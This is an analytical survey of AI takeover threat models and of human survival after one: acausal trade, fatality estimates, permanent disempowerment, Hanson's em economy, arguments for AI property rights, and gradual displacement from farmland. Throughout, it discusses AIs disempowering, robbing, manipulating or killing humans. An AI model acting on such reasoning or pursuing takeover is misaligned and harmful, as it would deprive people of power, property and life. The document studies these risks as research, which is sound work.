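Aliens are the simplest example of such trading partners. As the AI spread through space, it might meet a civilisation that valued humans and would give something for them. An AI that expected this could keep people alive, or store scans of their brains, to trade later.

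Other proposals involve trade between parties that never meet. Suppose that humans succeeded in building AI that shared their goals, either somewhere too far away to exchange messages or in another branch of the universe, if some physicists' interpretation of quantum mechanics is right. They might want to help humans who had failed. They could work out what the AI here wanted and produce some of it where they lived if they predicted that the AI would spare the people in its power. The AI could work out that they would make this offer. Researchers call this acausal trade because neither side can affect the other.

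A related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, depends on an AI believing that many distant agents reason as it does. Its own decision to be generous would then be evidence that they were being generous too, perhaps towards things the AI valued. That could give it a reason to look after what those agents valued, which might include creatures like humans.

Christiano suggests that humans who care about survival could also run simulations of AIs that wrongly believed they had won, and reward the ones that treated their captives kindly. A real AI that could not tell whether it was in such a simulation might treat humans kindly in case it was.

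These reasons work only if the AI takes them seriously, and Greenblatt says it is not obvious that it would. They also require someone willing to pay. Greenblatt concedes that nearly all distant humans and aliens might have better uses for their wealth, but thinks it would be enough if a small fraction of them spent a little. A commenter on the version on Redwood's site is much more doubtful, and gives about a 1% chance that payment from humans in other branches would save people here. If humanity loses, he expects it to have lost in almost every branch, so the few surviving ones would have little to bargain with. He gives aliens a 5–10% chance, since they would have to care about humans in particular and not accept a trillion happy beings somewhere else as a substitute. Oliver Habryka, who took part in the exchange that Christiano began, finds the case from trade stronger than the case from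 kindness, but sees a circularity in it, because humans have something to bargain with only if they have some chance of keeping control of AI.

Another difficulty is that buyers might want different things. Another commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that some aliens might pay more for an untouched stored copy of humanity than for people who had gone on living and changing, and that others might want a zoo. An AI that did not yet know its buyers could keep scans, which it could sell to almost any of them. Greenblatt replies that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something as bad for humans as killing them. He may be right, but payment could still save some version of humanity without leaving anyone a place to live on Earth.

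In his later estimates, Greenblatt relies more on trade than on an AI's own kindness. He gives about a 35% chance that an AI would care enough to use more than one part in ten billion of its resources for human survival, and about a 75% chance that trade would lead it to do so, provided the AI cares about such trades and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If those conditions held and the two motives were independent, there would be about an 84% chance of at least one, close to the 85% in his original notes. But he agrees that they are correlated. If humans would not bother to rescue other humans, that would be evidence against both rescue through trade and AI kindness. The combined chance should therefore be lower than 84%.

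### The estimate that expects few survivors

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, John-Clark Levin thinks Greenblatt assigns too much probability to intermediate death tolls. Levin expects AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone.

Levin's main reason is that people would fight back. An AI would need an oddly balanced attitude to disempower humanity without killing and then kill billions as a by-product of its factories. If people saw that the oceans were about to boil, they would resist desperately, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. Levin also thinks that defences tend to hold until they suddenly fail. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect its civilians from massacre until it is beaten. He compares the outcomes to those of fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board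 and few of which kill an intermediate share.

He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh a month's delay against a few galaxies. Today's models often misbehave when they slip into something like a hallucination or a malicious persona, and he expects later models to show some of the same irrationality.

Levin estimates a 29% chance that humans go extinct or that only a tiny fraction survive in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills more than 1% but less than 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These estimates include futures without a takeover. He says they imply that a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. That figure is correct if the 63% consists entirely of futures without a takeover and the middle cases kill half of humanity on average, since 29% plus half of 8%, divided by the remaining 37%, is about 89%.

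The estimate therefore leaves almost no probability for a takeover that most people survive. The argument about resistance is good, but it applies mainly before the AI has won. In Greenblatt's account, the AI already holds practically all power when it starts to ruin the climate, and there may be no army left to resist. The airliner comparison is weaker, because the dispute is about whether an AI would care how many people live, and nothing in a plane crash corresponds to that. Levin also counts a small human zoo together with extinction, so readers can't tell from his 29% how likely he thinks it is that anyone would be left with a place to live.

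### Permanent disempowerment as the likely outcome

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, presents survival without power as a likely future if AI development stays on its present course and soon produces AIs that can advance technology without human help. The essay adds that the survivors might live well, because a mature superintelligence would want nothing that humans produce and so would have no reason to keep them as farmers keep chickens.

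Humans would also avoid the fate of endangered species, which often disappear because saving them is expensive, or because too few people notice in time and manage to work together. A superintelligence with an overwhelming advantage could protect humanity easily, and would need only a minimal regard for people to do so. Humans with that much regard for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses would be unwilling to let it die if saving it was safe and took almost no resources. The essay suggests that training on human writing, together with half-successful attempts at alignment, might produce this minimal regard.

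It adds a reason why this regard might last. The first AIs to match the best humans would face the same danger humans face now, that a more capable successor might not share their goals. They might therefore press for a pause until they knew how to build a superintelligence safely. If they succeeded, the superintelligence's values would probably be close to theirs, including any slight concern for humans.

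Under such rulers, people could have the best lives that their share of matter and energy allowed, but they would lose the rest of the universe. No human mind could ever grow to match the strongest AIs, because computation needs matter and humans would have only a tiny share of it. In the very distant future, that share would also limit how long people and their societies could last. The essay treats this as a terrible bargain, since humanity could wait a thousand years to build such machines and lose almost nothing.

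In the comments, its author gives roughly a 20% chance of extinction, a 2% chance that humans get a significant part of the reachable universe, and perhaps a 1% chance of a future that badly distorts what humans would have wanted. That leaves more than three-quarters for permanent disempowerment. A commenter objects that this outcome depends on a fragile balance, since people would die out if AIs valued them slightly less and get real power if AIs valued them slightly more. But the balance looks less fragile if Christiano's figures are right, because an AI could spend anything from a billionth to a thousandth of its resources on humans, a millionfold range, and they would survive without power.

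The 20% is not directly comparable to Greenblatt's 25%, because "the future of humanity" in this essay means whatever minds descend from today's civilisation, which may include no biological humans. The author even allows that a stingy superintelligence might let everyone now alive die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, which Greenblatt would count as extinction. The author also allows that humanity might have no land or separate region of its own, and might be harmless to the AIs because it had no direct access to the physical world.

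Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve possible futures. In the zookeeper scenario, a superintelligent AI replaces humans but keeps a few of them alive, much as people keep animals in a zoo. These humans may be safe and even admired, but they aren't free. In the protector god scenario, the AI intervenes only to prevent catastrophes and otherwise lets people run their own affairs. The AI would give up a negligible share of its resources in either case, so people cannot tell from the size of that share whether they would be free.

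The view also leaves open how many people would survive. An AI that wanted humanity to survive, but did not care about each person, could keep only a few thousand people alive. Under Greenblatt's method, that outcome would count as about eight billion deaths but not as extinction.

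## The view that humans would live as property owners outside the machine cities

On another view, humans would live on income from their own property, whereas the survivors in the previous section depend on an AI's goodwill or on payments from distant strangers. Machines would do the work and occupy the best industrial sites. Humans would live elsewhere but keep legal title to land, houses and company shares, and they could be rich and safe even on marginal land.

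### Hot cities and distant owners

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has developed the most detailed version of this view. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a world run by ems, his word for working software copies of human brains. A company could train one em for a job and copy it a million times. Hanson expects competition among the copies to push wages down until they barely cover the hardware and power an em runs on. Humans couldn't buy food and shelter on such wages, so they would all have to retire.

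Ems would crowd together because they think so fast. The typical em runs at about a thousand times human speed, so every delay feels a thousand times longer to it. A person takes very roughly a tenth of a second to react to something, which is equivalent to a ten-thousandth of a second for this em. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, enough for a message to go 15 kilometres and an answer to come back. Two such ems can therefore talk in virtual reality without a noticeable lag only if they are within about 15 kilometres of each other. An hour's journey would feel like six weeks. Traffic limits the size of human cities, but ems who meet in virtual reality cause very little of it, so most of them could live in a few enormous cities.

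An em city's computers would give off a lot of heat. In Hanson's picture, pipes for cooling and transport fill about half the city's volume. They bring in icy water and carry it out close to boiling, while hot air rises from the city into tall clouds. Cold seawater would be worth more to ems than good soil. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, reports that Hanson expects em cities near the poles and the coast, with the first one perhaps in Norway. Humans would live far away without having to be driven out, because the cities would be too hot for them and the space too valuable for human housing. They would keep nearly all the world's farmland, since ems would have little use for it.

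Humans would live on investments. The em economy would grow entirely from things humans owned, so as a group they could start with a large stake in it. Hanson's working guess is that this economy would double every month, which would turn $10,000 in shares that kept pace into about $41 million in a year. But humans' shares might not keep pace. Reason's reviewer expects cleverer ems to outcompete human investors and draw wealth towards the companies that ems control.

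A person whose only asset was the ability to work would have no income. Hanson told Gizmodo that people without assets "may or may not get charity from other humans." In *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he recommends making sure in advance that everyone has assets or insurance, because the change could be over within five years of starting.

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar argument about AI in general. If nobody can get rich by working, and everyone has equally good AI investment advice, then all fortunes grow at the same rate and the ranking of rich and poor hardly changes. A family that starts with nothing would still have nothing. Humans could therefore be rich collectively, as Hanson claims, while a great many of them are destitute.

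The owners might not have long to enjoy their money. Hanson told MIT IDE that ems would leave the rest of the Earth to humans "at least for a while." He expects the age of ems to last only a year or two in human time before something stranger replaces it. According to Reason, he thinks the economies that follow could fill the Earth within a few decades.

### Whether rich people can be marginal

In his book's introduction, Hanson compares the humans of this future to the foragers and subsistence farmers whom the industrial world has marginalized. Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason, objected to the word "marginalized" in a 2016 review on Econlib. He argues that if foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's shares and housing, nobody would call them marginalized, even if none of them ever ran a company. By Hanson's own description, humans would be outnumbered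 but extremely wealthy and ultimately in charge. Ems would dominate them no more than a firm's ordinary workers dominate its shareholders.

Caplan makes a good case about wealth, since Hanson's humans are marginal only in where they live and what they do. He is less convincing about who would be in charge. Hanson replied to the review that ems might not be easy to control, noting that shareholders have little control over public companies today. Shareholders also depend on courts and police to enforce their claims, and ems would presumably staff both.

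Hanson bases his view that ems would keep enforcing human claims on how people treat retirees today. People don't kill retirees and take their savings, because doing so would endanger the legal and financial systems that everyone relies on, and because most people have ties to someone who has retired. Ems would never expect to become human, but they would expect to retire, which for them means running at a much slower speed. A retired em would be about as easy to rob as a human.

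Caplan thinks this is far too weak, because ems would live through so many generations in each human year. If each generation had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, he calculates, the risk per human year would be around 40%. To reach 40%, there would have to be about 100 generations a year. If ems ran at a thousand times human speed and a generation lasted 25 of their years, there would be only 40, and the annual risk would be about 18%, which is still far too high for anyone planning a retirement.

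Caplan does not expect a massacre, because he thinks employers would copy the most docile people. In his shorter assessment, *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he writes that humans will stay in charge as long as AIs are psychologically like robots. Hanson's hope for humans rests on the ems' law rather than their character.

### Choosing a country to retire in

Years before the book, Hanson (2009) argued for the importance of law in *Prefer Law To Values*. He recalled a workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He thought they had overlooked the larger issue, and asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another.

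People choosing where to live would want to be near people they knew and liked, find good things at low prices, sell their skills, and be safe from robbery and violence. Few would choose based on what the inhabitants believe. A retiree would worry less about selling skills but just as much about robbery. Hanson thinks humans among far more capable robots would be in a similar position. They would have little to sell, so they would mostly need the robots to respect their property. If the robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves, he thinks, human savings should buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a vast and rich universe.

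In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson makes a similar reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Our distant ancestors had good reason to fear strangers, because their ways of keeping the peace worked only among people they knew. People have since developed trade, contracts, law and treaties, which work between parties who look and think very differently.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a response to Hanson on LessWrong, objects that an AI that wanted humans to flourish would be much better for them than one that only traded with them. That is surely true, but it doesn't show how to build such an AI. A commenter under Hanson's 2009 post raised a harder objection, that if engineers can make robots that obey the law, they can presumably give them other good values as well. Hanson's argument survives this objection only if robots would obey the law because they needed it to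 deal with each other.

The comparison with retirement also leaves out some of the protections a pensioner has abroad. A British pensioner in Portugal can go home if things go badly, can ask an embassy for help, and lives among people who will one day be pensioners too. Humans in a robot world would have nowhere else to go, and the robots would never become humans.

### Zones on Earth and industry in space

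In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark describes such a world, which he calls the libertarian utopia, where the Earth is divided into three kinds of zone. In the machine-only zones, robots run factories and computing centres, and nothing is alive. In the mixed zones, humans live alongside robots, software minds and people who have merged with machines. The human-only zones ban technologically enhanced people and machines with human-level intelligence or above, so life there resembles life today with more money and convenience. Property rights hold everywhere. Humans have sold or leased some of their land to the machines, whose economy is so productive that the proceeds give those humans a comfortable income.

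Tegmark doubts that this would last. The inventor Ray Kurzweil suggested that machines would respect humans out of gratitude for creating them. Tegmark answers that humans can feel gratitude too, yet they use contraception to thwart the genes that made them.

In his 1999 book *Robot*, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. He wanted humans to use the law, while they still controlled it, to tax robot companies and pay everyone a pension from birth. The law would also restrict industry on Earth so tightly that growing companies would move into space. People who wanted to become something more than human would also have to leave Earth.

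Moravec's plan is kinder than Hanson's scenario to people who own nothing, since everyone gets a pension. It would also keep good land as well as bad for humans. But it requires much more of the machines, which would have to obey a law that ordered them off Earth and made them pay for people who gave them nothing in return. Companies in the asteroid belt would also be hard to tax. Moravec expected humans to retire comfortably and then gradually disappear.

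### Why AIs might protect property they could seize

In *The case for AI property rights*, last revised in January 2026, Guive Assadi tries to explain why powerful machines would obey property law. Assadi, the chief of staff of Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, argues that humans would be safer if AIs could own property themselves. Property would give an AI something to lose by rebelling, because its savings would depend on the property system for their value. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips might find it safer to work and buy them than to start a war.

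Assadi asks why the rest of the United States doesn't confiscate Alaska, whose property is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take away Alaskans' rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Some Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason is that every other owner would worry that their property would be taken next. People who expect to lose what they build also stop building, which would leave less for everyone to buy, including those who took the property.

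Assadi supports this with Soviet "War Communism", the policy of 1918 to 1921 under which the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation and requisitioned crops. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Filan for the podcast AXRP, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. It is hard to tell how much of this decline the policy caused, because Russia was fighting a civil war at the time and had just lost much of its economy in a world war. The example is still fair evidence that confiscation on that scale does great damage when the victims are the people who do the work.

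Assadi thinks AIs could respect property without having human values. For most of human history, hunter-gatherers had little property, and in some groups a skilled hunter who kept refusing to share his kills risked ridicule, exile and finally murder. Assadi reasons that if people without a strong instinct for property built large economies that depend on it, AIs could come to depend on it too.

Assadi would give property only to later AIs with goals that persist from one task to the next, not to today's AIs. Those later AIs could earn wages and hold land, shares or bonds. Humans could own the same things, including the companies that build AIs, but not the AIs themselves. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, asked why anyone would pay to build a machine that kept its wages. Assadi answered that companies would have to build AIs that wanted to pay them back, which would give them a commercial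 reason to get the AIs' goals right. Alternatively, the law could give the company a share of its AI's earnings.

In Assadi's argument, humans could live entirely on rents and dividends, so they would not need to do anything useful. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also want rights for AIs, but their argument depends on human labour being useful to AIs.

### The game behind the argument

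Assadi describes secure property as the answer to a coordination game, in which each party's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. An example with made-up numbers shows how this could protect humans.

Suppose two AIs, A and B, are equally powerful. Each gets 4 a year from what it can make and guard by itself. Each gets another 6 from trade and investment, but only while they trust each other not to steal. Humans own land that would be worth 4 a year to the AIs. If either AI seizes it, the trust collapses and both AIs lose their 6. If both seize it, they split the land.

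| | B respects human property | B seizes it |
|---|---|---|
| A respects human property | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 4, B gets 8 |
| A seizes it | A gets 8, B gets 4 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

If A expects B to respect human property, A should respect it too, because it gets 10 instead of 8. If A expects B to seize the land, A should join in, because it gets 6 instead of 4. Both outcomes are stable, so which one occurs depends on what each AI expects the other to do. Both can base their expectations on existing law, which makes it a focal point, an arrangement people settle on because everyone expects everyone else to. This doesn't require either AI to like humans or buy anything from them.

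The protection depends on how much the land is worth. If it were worth more than 6, A would gain by seizing it alone, even though its trade with B would collapse. Humans would therefore be safer owning land the machines hardly wanted, so the argument is stronger for the people on the plateau than for the people in the valley. Growth in the machine economy could help both groups, since trust among AIs might become worth far more than anything humans owned.

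The example also assumes that robbing humans destroys the AIs' trust in each other. If A and B could divide the land and go on trading as before, they would get 12 each. They would still come out ahead if the robbery destroyed less than a third of the value of their trust.

### Whether AIs could rob humans and nobody else

Simon Lermen (2026), in *On Owning Galaxies*, thinks AIs might well develop a system for respecting one another's property, but sees no reason why it would include humans. Just as dogs mark trees and humans sign contracts, superintelligences would have their own arrangement, and humans would not be party to it. If every AI could see that the rule was "rob only humans", no AI would have reason to feel less safe when humans were robbed.

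English law once drew such a line between men and married women. Until Parliament changed the law in 1870 and 1882, a wife's money and goods generally became her husband's, and he controlled her land. Men did not feel that this endangered their own property, since they could not become wives. The parallel is imperfect, because wives lost their property under a long-established rule, whereas Assadi describes a sudden seizure from owners whose rights everybody had recognized. But it shows that a large group can go without secure property for centuries while trade flourishes.

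Assadi's best answer is that AIs would differ a great deal from each other. In the interview, he imagines weak A-type AIs, middling B-types and excellent C-types. Filan suggests that the AIs could distinguish between those who do useful work and those who do none, which would leave the A-types safe. But Assadi expects the A-types to become obsolete too, and by then they would own savings and produce nothing, like the humans. A rule that lets the unproductive lose everything would therefore threaten any AI that expects to stop working.

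This works as long as AIs keep improving and older ones can't upgrade themselves. Filan thinks AIs would be easier to upgrade than people, since engineers can design them to be upgraded. Assadi replies that if AIs can keep upgrading, perhaps humans can too. He is also unsure that progress would ever make one kind of AI permanently the best, because fashions and social arrangements would keep changing what counts as useful.

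Filan imagines a case where one kind of AI nevertheless has nothing to fear: these AIs do 60% of the work, weaker AIs do 40%, and humans do none. Assadi thinks the strong AIs would still hesitate to rob humans, because the weaker AIs might get scared and strike, or at least demand higher wages. Filan points out that the strong AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi answers that the weaker AIs might destroy those computers first. They agree that how hard the computers would be to destroy is an open question.

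Assadi also doubts that AIs would see "AIs against humans" as the natural division. Most differences between groups never lead to war, and he expects many organizations to contain both humans and AIs. He thinks people could create that division by treating AIs as slaves. Slave revolts have sometimes ended in massacres of free people, such as the killing of the French in Haiti in 1804.

Another possible line would separate parties that can make extremely reliable agreements from parties that can't. AIs might read each other's code, or jointly build what Assadi calls a treaty bot, an AI that enforces an agreement. They could then agree to rob humans and leave each other alone. Assadi doubts that such agreements would be reliable enough, because today's AIs are neural networks, whose workings are obscure even to the networks themselves, and because one party might hide a back door in the treaty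 bot. But he expects AIs to coordinate better than people do, and it is unclear how much better they would need to be. A few large groups of AIs might agree on a single theft even if they couldn't agree on everything.

### Owners who produce nothing and cannot fight

Filan doubts the Alaska example mainly because Alaskans work, own guns and are in much the same position as other Americans. A human in 2100 who produced nothing would lack all these protections. Assadi replies that even weak groups can inflict heavy losses on a conqueror, as insurgencies often have, but he relies more on what AIs would think about their own obsolescence.

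He also answers the worry that AI business would become too complicated for humans to take part in. A man who sells ice cream on a beach could not explain Amazon's corporate structure or its software, but Amazon doesn't seize his cart. He argues that parties that develop under the same law can deal with each other at whatever level the simpler one understands. The example is fair but incomplete. The ice cream seller is safe partly because the state, which is stronger than Amazon, protects him, and Amazon did not write the criminal law and does not command the police.

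Filan also presses Assadi on animals. Many animals can grasp that they don't want to die, yet people kill pigs without worrying that AIs will one day treat people the same way. Assadi answers that pigs kill other animals and so take no part in a rule against killing. He adds that until recently hardly anyone had thought about successors to humanity, while every AI would know that better ones were coming. By the time such AIs exist, people will be thinking about their successors too, so their treatment of pigs will be a fairer test of his argument. He does say he would think about becoming a vegetarian again.

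*On Owning Galaxies* argues that property has always depended on force. Lermen asks whether the head of an AI company who controlled a personally obedient superintelligence would step down because the board had a legal right to dismiss him. He also notes that the Spanish simply took the Aztecs' gold. Assadi replies that conquerors have seldom taken everything, and that the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. He accepts that the colonization of Tasmania came close to total expropriation, and thinks the danger is greatest when a separate and far stronger society suddenly arrives. If AIs developed gradually within human institutions, he would expect them to depend on those institutions.

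He says in both the essay and the interview that his argument does not apply to a single AI that can do everything by itself. Such an AI would have no trading partners to alarm. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own programs so fast that they leave everybody else behind, at 5–10%. A much larger share of the people who worry about AI expect something like this, and his proposal would do little about the scenario they expect.

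A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* gives a different reason property might survive. Companies already try to train AIs to follow published rules, which include obeying the law. If that training succeeded, superintelligent AIs might give governments good advice and keep the existing economy running, with money still worth something, because nobody had the time or power to replace it. This is a plausible way for owners to stay rich, but it depends on the training working, and other commenters think developers are failing at it. Lermen adds that an AI that cared about humanity's interests would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it arrived.

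Even with many AIs, a single theft might lead to others. Filan supposes that each AI has a 0.5% chance of robbing humans, and that after the first robbery the others have less reason to hold back. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance of at least one robbery would be about 63%. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning and hopes that AIs would police each other. They would have a motive to do so, but each might prefer to leave it to the others.

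Assadi guesses that the risk of something like extinction or human slavery is 5–10% if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These estimates do not cover smaller losses. He thinks a war between humans and AIs could end with humans keeping only part of what they had owned. That would count as a good outcome on his scale, but it might well leave humans with the worst land.

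### Contracts that owners do not understand

Even an AI that would never break the law might be able to take people's property. Lermen argues that a sufficiently advanced AI could get people to legally sign away everything they own. Assadi's example of the ice cream seller does little to answer this argument, because Amazon doesn't particularly want his cart. If Amazon did want it and could predict his every reaction, he might sell it for less than he needed to live on and believe he had got a good deal.

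Courts can cancel a sale if the buyer lied or exploited someone who could not understand the terms. If they applied the same standard to a superintelligence, they might have to cancel nearly every contract it made with a human, including the leases that were supposed to support people. Owners could hire their own AI lawyers, but they could not easily check whether those lawyers were loyal to them.

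The simplest safeguard would be to forbid humans to sell their last piece of land. This would make their position more like that of people on a reserve, since they could no longer sell everything and leave. The ban would also last only until somebody changed it. Tegmark thinks machines might persuade the inhabitants of human-only zones to campaign for that change. He adds that not every seller would need to be fooled, because even people who hated the machines might sell some land to save a sick child.

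## The view that competition would push humans off good land

People could lose the best land even if no machine robbed or deceived them. Whoever earns the most from a field can usually pay the most for it. If machines earned more from farmland than farmers did, they could buy or rent it field by field, and food from the remaining fields would cost more. Even if companies, voters and customers each made choices that looked sensible at the time, most people might end up unable to afford the places where they now live.

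People who fear this agree with Robin Hanson that law and markets would last for some time, but they doubt that humans would keep enough money or political power to protect themselves through either.

### From office software to famine

Critch and Tsimerman (2025) tell a complete story of this kind in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. Andrew Critch works at an AI safety research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician at the University of Toronto. The story is their example of how omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, could happen without anyone intending it. They present it as a possibility that people can still avoid.

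In the story, language models take over business correspondence by 2026, and customers who reach a human ask to speak to a machine instead. Humanoid robots spread from 2027. They do laundry, accounts and deliveries, and middle-class professionals increasingly need one to keep up at work. Robots also make patient, discreet friends, and many of them argue fervently that they are sentient, because people have trained or asked them to. By 2028 or 2029, people widely debate whether robots are slaves, and more and more jurisdictions grant some of them legal rights.

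AI systems enter politics as advisers to politicians, who come close to promising to follow all of their AI's advice. Measurable parts of the economy improve, and people in many regions benefit. Some countries then let AIs run for office. In 2030, unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons, pledging to give their earnings to charity and to pay small dividends to their creators and supporters. Soon they do most of the world's producing and buying, and humans are a minority of both consumers and voters. Only a few people still matter economically, as owners of robots in places where the law allows it.

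At this point, in one region after another, farmland earns more under solar panels and other machine infrastructure than it does from farming. Food runs short, and in some places pollution that is harmless to machines poisons people. Humans protest, but they have no economic or political power and robots greatly outnumber them. Some turn to violence, and the machines kill them as pests. Within a few years after farming ends worldwide, most of the remaining humans have died of starvation or other side effects of the machine economy.

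The early steps are the most believable because each appeals to the people who take it. The famine is harder to explain. Critch and Tsimerman do not say what the farms' owners did with the money, or why robots that had pledged their earnings to charity would let people starve. The harm also becomes intentional once machines kill protesters, though by then humans have already lost most of their food supply.

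### An economy that could do without people

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives an earlier account of the same danger, in which companies displace people. Idealists might set up companies that run themselves, hoping to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more efficient or transparent. Other self-running companies might take up mining, oil drilling and forestry, and sell raw materials to the first ones. If some group of these companies could keep an economy running and growing without humans, people could no longer influence it by refusing to trade. Most people would also have no power to bid for humanity's survival.

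The danger would then come from side effects. Machines can already work under the sea and on Mars, while people can survive only in a much narrower range of conditions. A machine economy's waste or resource use would probably destroy something people need, unless the leading companies agreed to provide a kind of welfare and environmental protection for reasons unrelated to what people produce. Since no single person or organisation would have built this economy, perhaps nobody would have taken responsibility for making it safe.

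In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from markets to culture and government. They first explain why markets have served people as well as they have. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and for over a century about 60% of national output has gone to pay for labour. People can buy things like coffee mostly because somebody needs their work and pays them for it. If AI did that work, households would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to make what households want.

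In the milder outcome they describe, people live on investments or public payments and may be richer than today, but their share of all spending shrinks. Growth figures look excellent but don't show that most of the economy now serves machines. In the worse outcome, AIs outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even though the economy is very rich. Companies might also stop maintaining supply chains that only humans use. Entertainment could still be cheap and abundant.

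People with a shrinking share of a growing economy can still buy more every year. If human incomes doubled while the machine economy grew a hundredfold, people would be poorer only if the things they needed more than doubled in price. Such price rises seem unlikely for clothes or medicine, which machines could make ever more cheaply, but more likely for anything that needs a lot of land.

### Wheat against electricity

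Suppose a hectare of good farmland yields 8 tonnes of wheat a year, which sell for $200 a tonne. The same hectare under solar panels yields 500 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, which sell for $50 each. These are round figures for illustration, and real ones vary widely by place and year.

| | Wheat | Solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output per hectare | 8 tonnes | 500 megawatt-hours |
| Price | $200 a tonne | $50 a megawatt-hour |
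| Yearly revenue | $1,600 | $25,000 |
| Yearly costs, including equipment | $1,300 | $20,000 |
| Left over to pay for the land | $300 | $5,000 |

A solar company could pay over sixteen times as much rent as a wheat farmer. Panels still do not cover most of the world's wheat fields, because buyers want only so much electricity. Panels in the same region all produce most at midday, so each new solar farm lowers the price that the others receive. If the price of electricity fell from $50 to about $41, the solar company could pay no more for the land than the farmer. Wheat would have to rise to almost $790 a tonne, nearly four times its starting price, for the farmer to match the solar company's original rent.

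The amount of farmland that panels take therefore depends mainly on how much electricity buyers want. The world now uses roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours a year. At 500 megawatt-hours a hectare, panels could supply all of it from 60 million hectares, less than 4% of the world's roughly 1.6 billion hectares of cropland. But if a machine economy used about 26 times as much electricity, all from panels on cropland, no cropland would be left for farming. Demand that started at today's world level and doubled every year would reach that point in under five years.

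As farmland became scarcer, people would pay more for wheat, which would protect some fields for as long as they had money. Someone who lived on wheat alone would eat about 270 kilograms a year. At $790 a tonne, that would cost about $210, which most people with any income could afford. But if machines paid $500 a megawatt-hour for electricity, wheat would have to sell for about $29,000 a tonne to compete for the same land, and a year's supply for one person would cost nearly $8,000.

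Electricity could not stay that expensive while machines had other places to put solar panels. The machines would presumably fill sunny deserts, and perhaps the sea or space, before paying such prices for farmland. Humans might then lose the deserts and keep cloudy green land. How soon the other sites ran out would depend on how quickly the machine economy grew and how easily it could move off Earth.

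### Who collects the higher rent

If humans owned the land when the machines started bidding for it, the machines would have to pay them. An owner could charge $5,000 a year for the hectare instead of $300, which many farmers would welcome. People who rent land would be worse off, because they would have to pay the higher rents.

Rents need not rise just because machines make other things cheap. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, works out when they would. In the model, people divide their resources among goods that machines make, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a basic good that also serves as money. When everyone values land and the basic good in the same proportion, total rent follows this equation:

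*pS* = (*β*/*γ*)(*M* − *qX*)

Here *p* is the rent on one unit of land and *S* is the amount of land, so *pS* is total rent. *M* is the total stock of the basic good, and *qX* is the part that goes into machine-made goods. *β* and *γ* measure how strongly people want land and the basic good. Total rent therefore rises only when people spend less on machine-made goods overall.

For example, suppose *β* equals *γ*, and there are 10 hectares and 100 units of the basic good. If 60 units go into machine-made goods, 40 remain, and the rent is 4 a hectare. If machines become so productive that 20 units are enough to make all the goods people want, 80 remain and the rent doubles to 8. But if people buy so much more of the cheaper goods that spending on them grows to 80, the rent falls to 2. Rents rise if halving the price makes people buy less than twice as much, and fall if it makes them buy more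 than twice as much.

Song used AI tools extensively for the derivations and writes that humans must still complete a final check of the proofs, though the equation itself follows in a few lines from the assumptions. A greater limitation for this question is that machine-made goods in the model take up no land. The model therefore leaves out solar panels that compete with wheat for the same field. That competition could raise rents even if spending on machine-made goods went up.

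Song's other main result is that, once spending on machine-made goods has settled, each person's share of the land in use is a weighted average of their share of purchasing power from other sources and their share of land ownership. With equal weights, someone who has 2% of the purchasing power and owns 10% of the land gets to use 6% of it. Someone who has 0.1% of the purchasing power and owns no land gets to use 0.05%.

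The buyers in the model could also be AIs, though Song does not treat them that way. Suppose AIs had almost all the other purchasing power while humans still owned all the land. With equal weights, humans would keep half the land for their own use and rent the rest to AIs. If land had a weight of only a tenth, they would keep a tenth. In either case, humans who owned no land would have almost none to use.

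Owning land would be worth a lot, but it would protect some owners better than others. A family that owns only its home would gain little from a high land price unless it moved somewhere cheaper, and the cheapest places would be those least useful to machines.

### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Governments can keep land off the market by zoning it for farming only or by owning it themselves, as the US federal government does with more than a quarter of the country. In 2024 Italy banned most new ground-mounted solar panels on farmland, even though solar companies could usually outbid farmers. While such a rule holds, a machine couldn't get the land by offering more money, so how much territory humans kept would depend on who makes the rules and for whose benefit.

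Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to serve citizens less once they no longer need them for taxes, labour and soldiers. They think this need, more than elections, has made governments look after people, and that it helps explain why states set up public schools and extended political rights. Even dictators need human police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI generated most tax revenue and did the policing, a government could neglect its citizens without losing much. It might also predict protests and prevent them.

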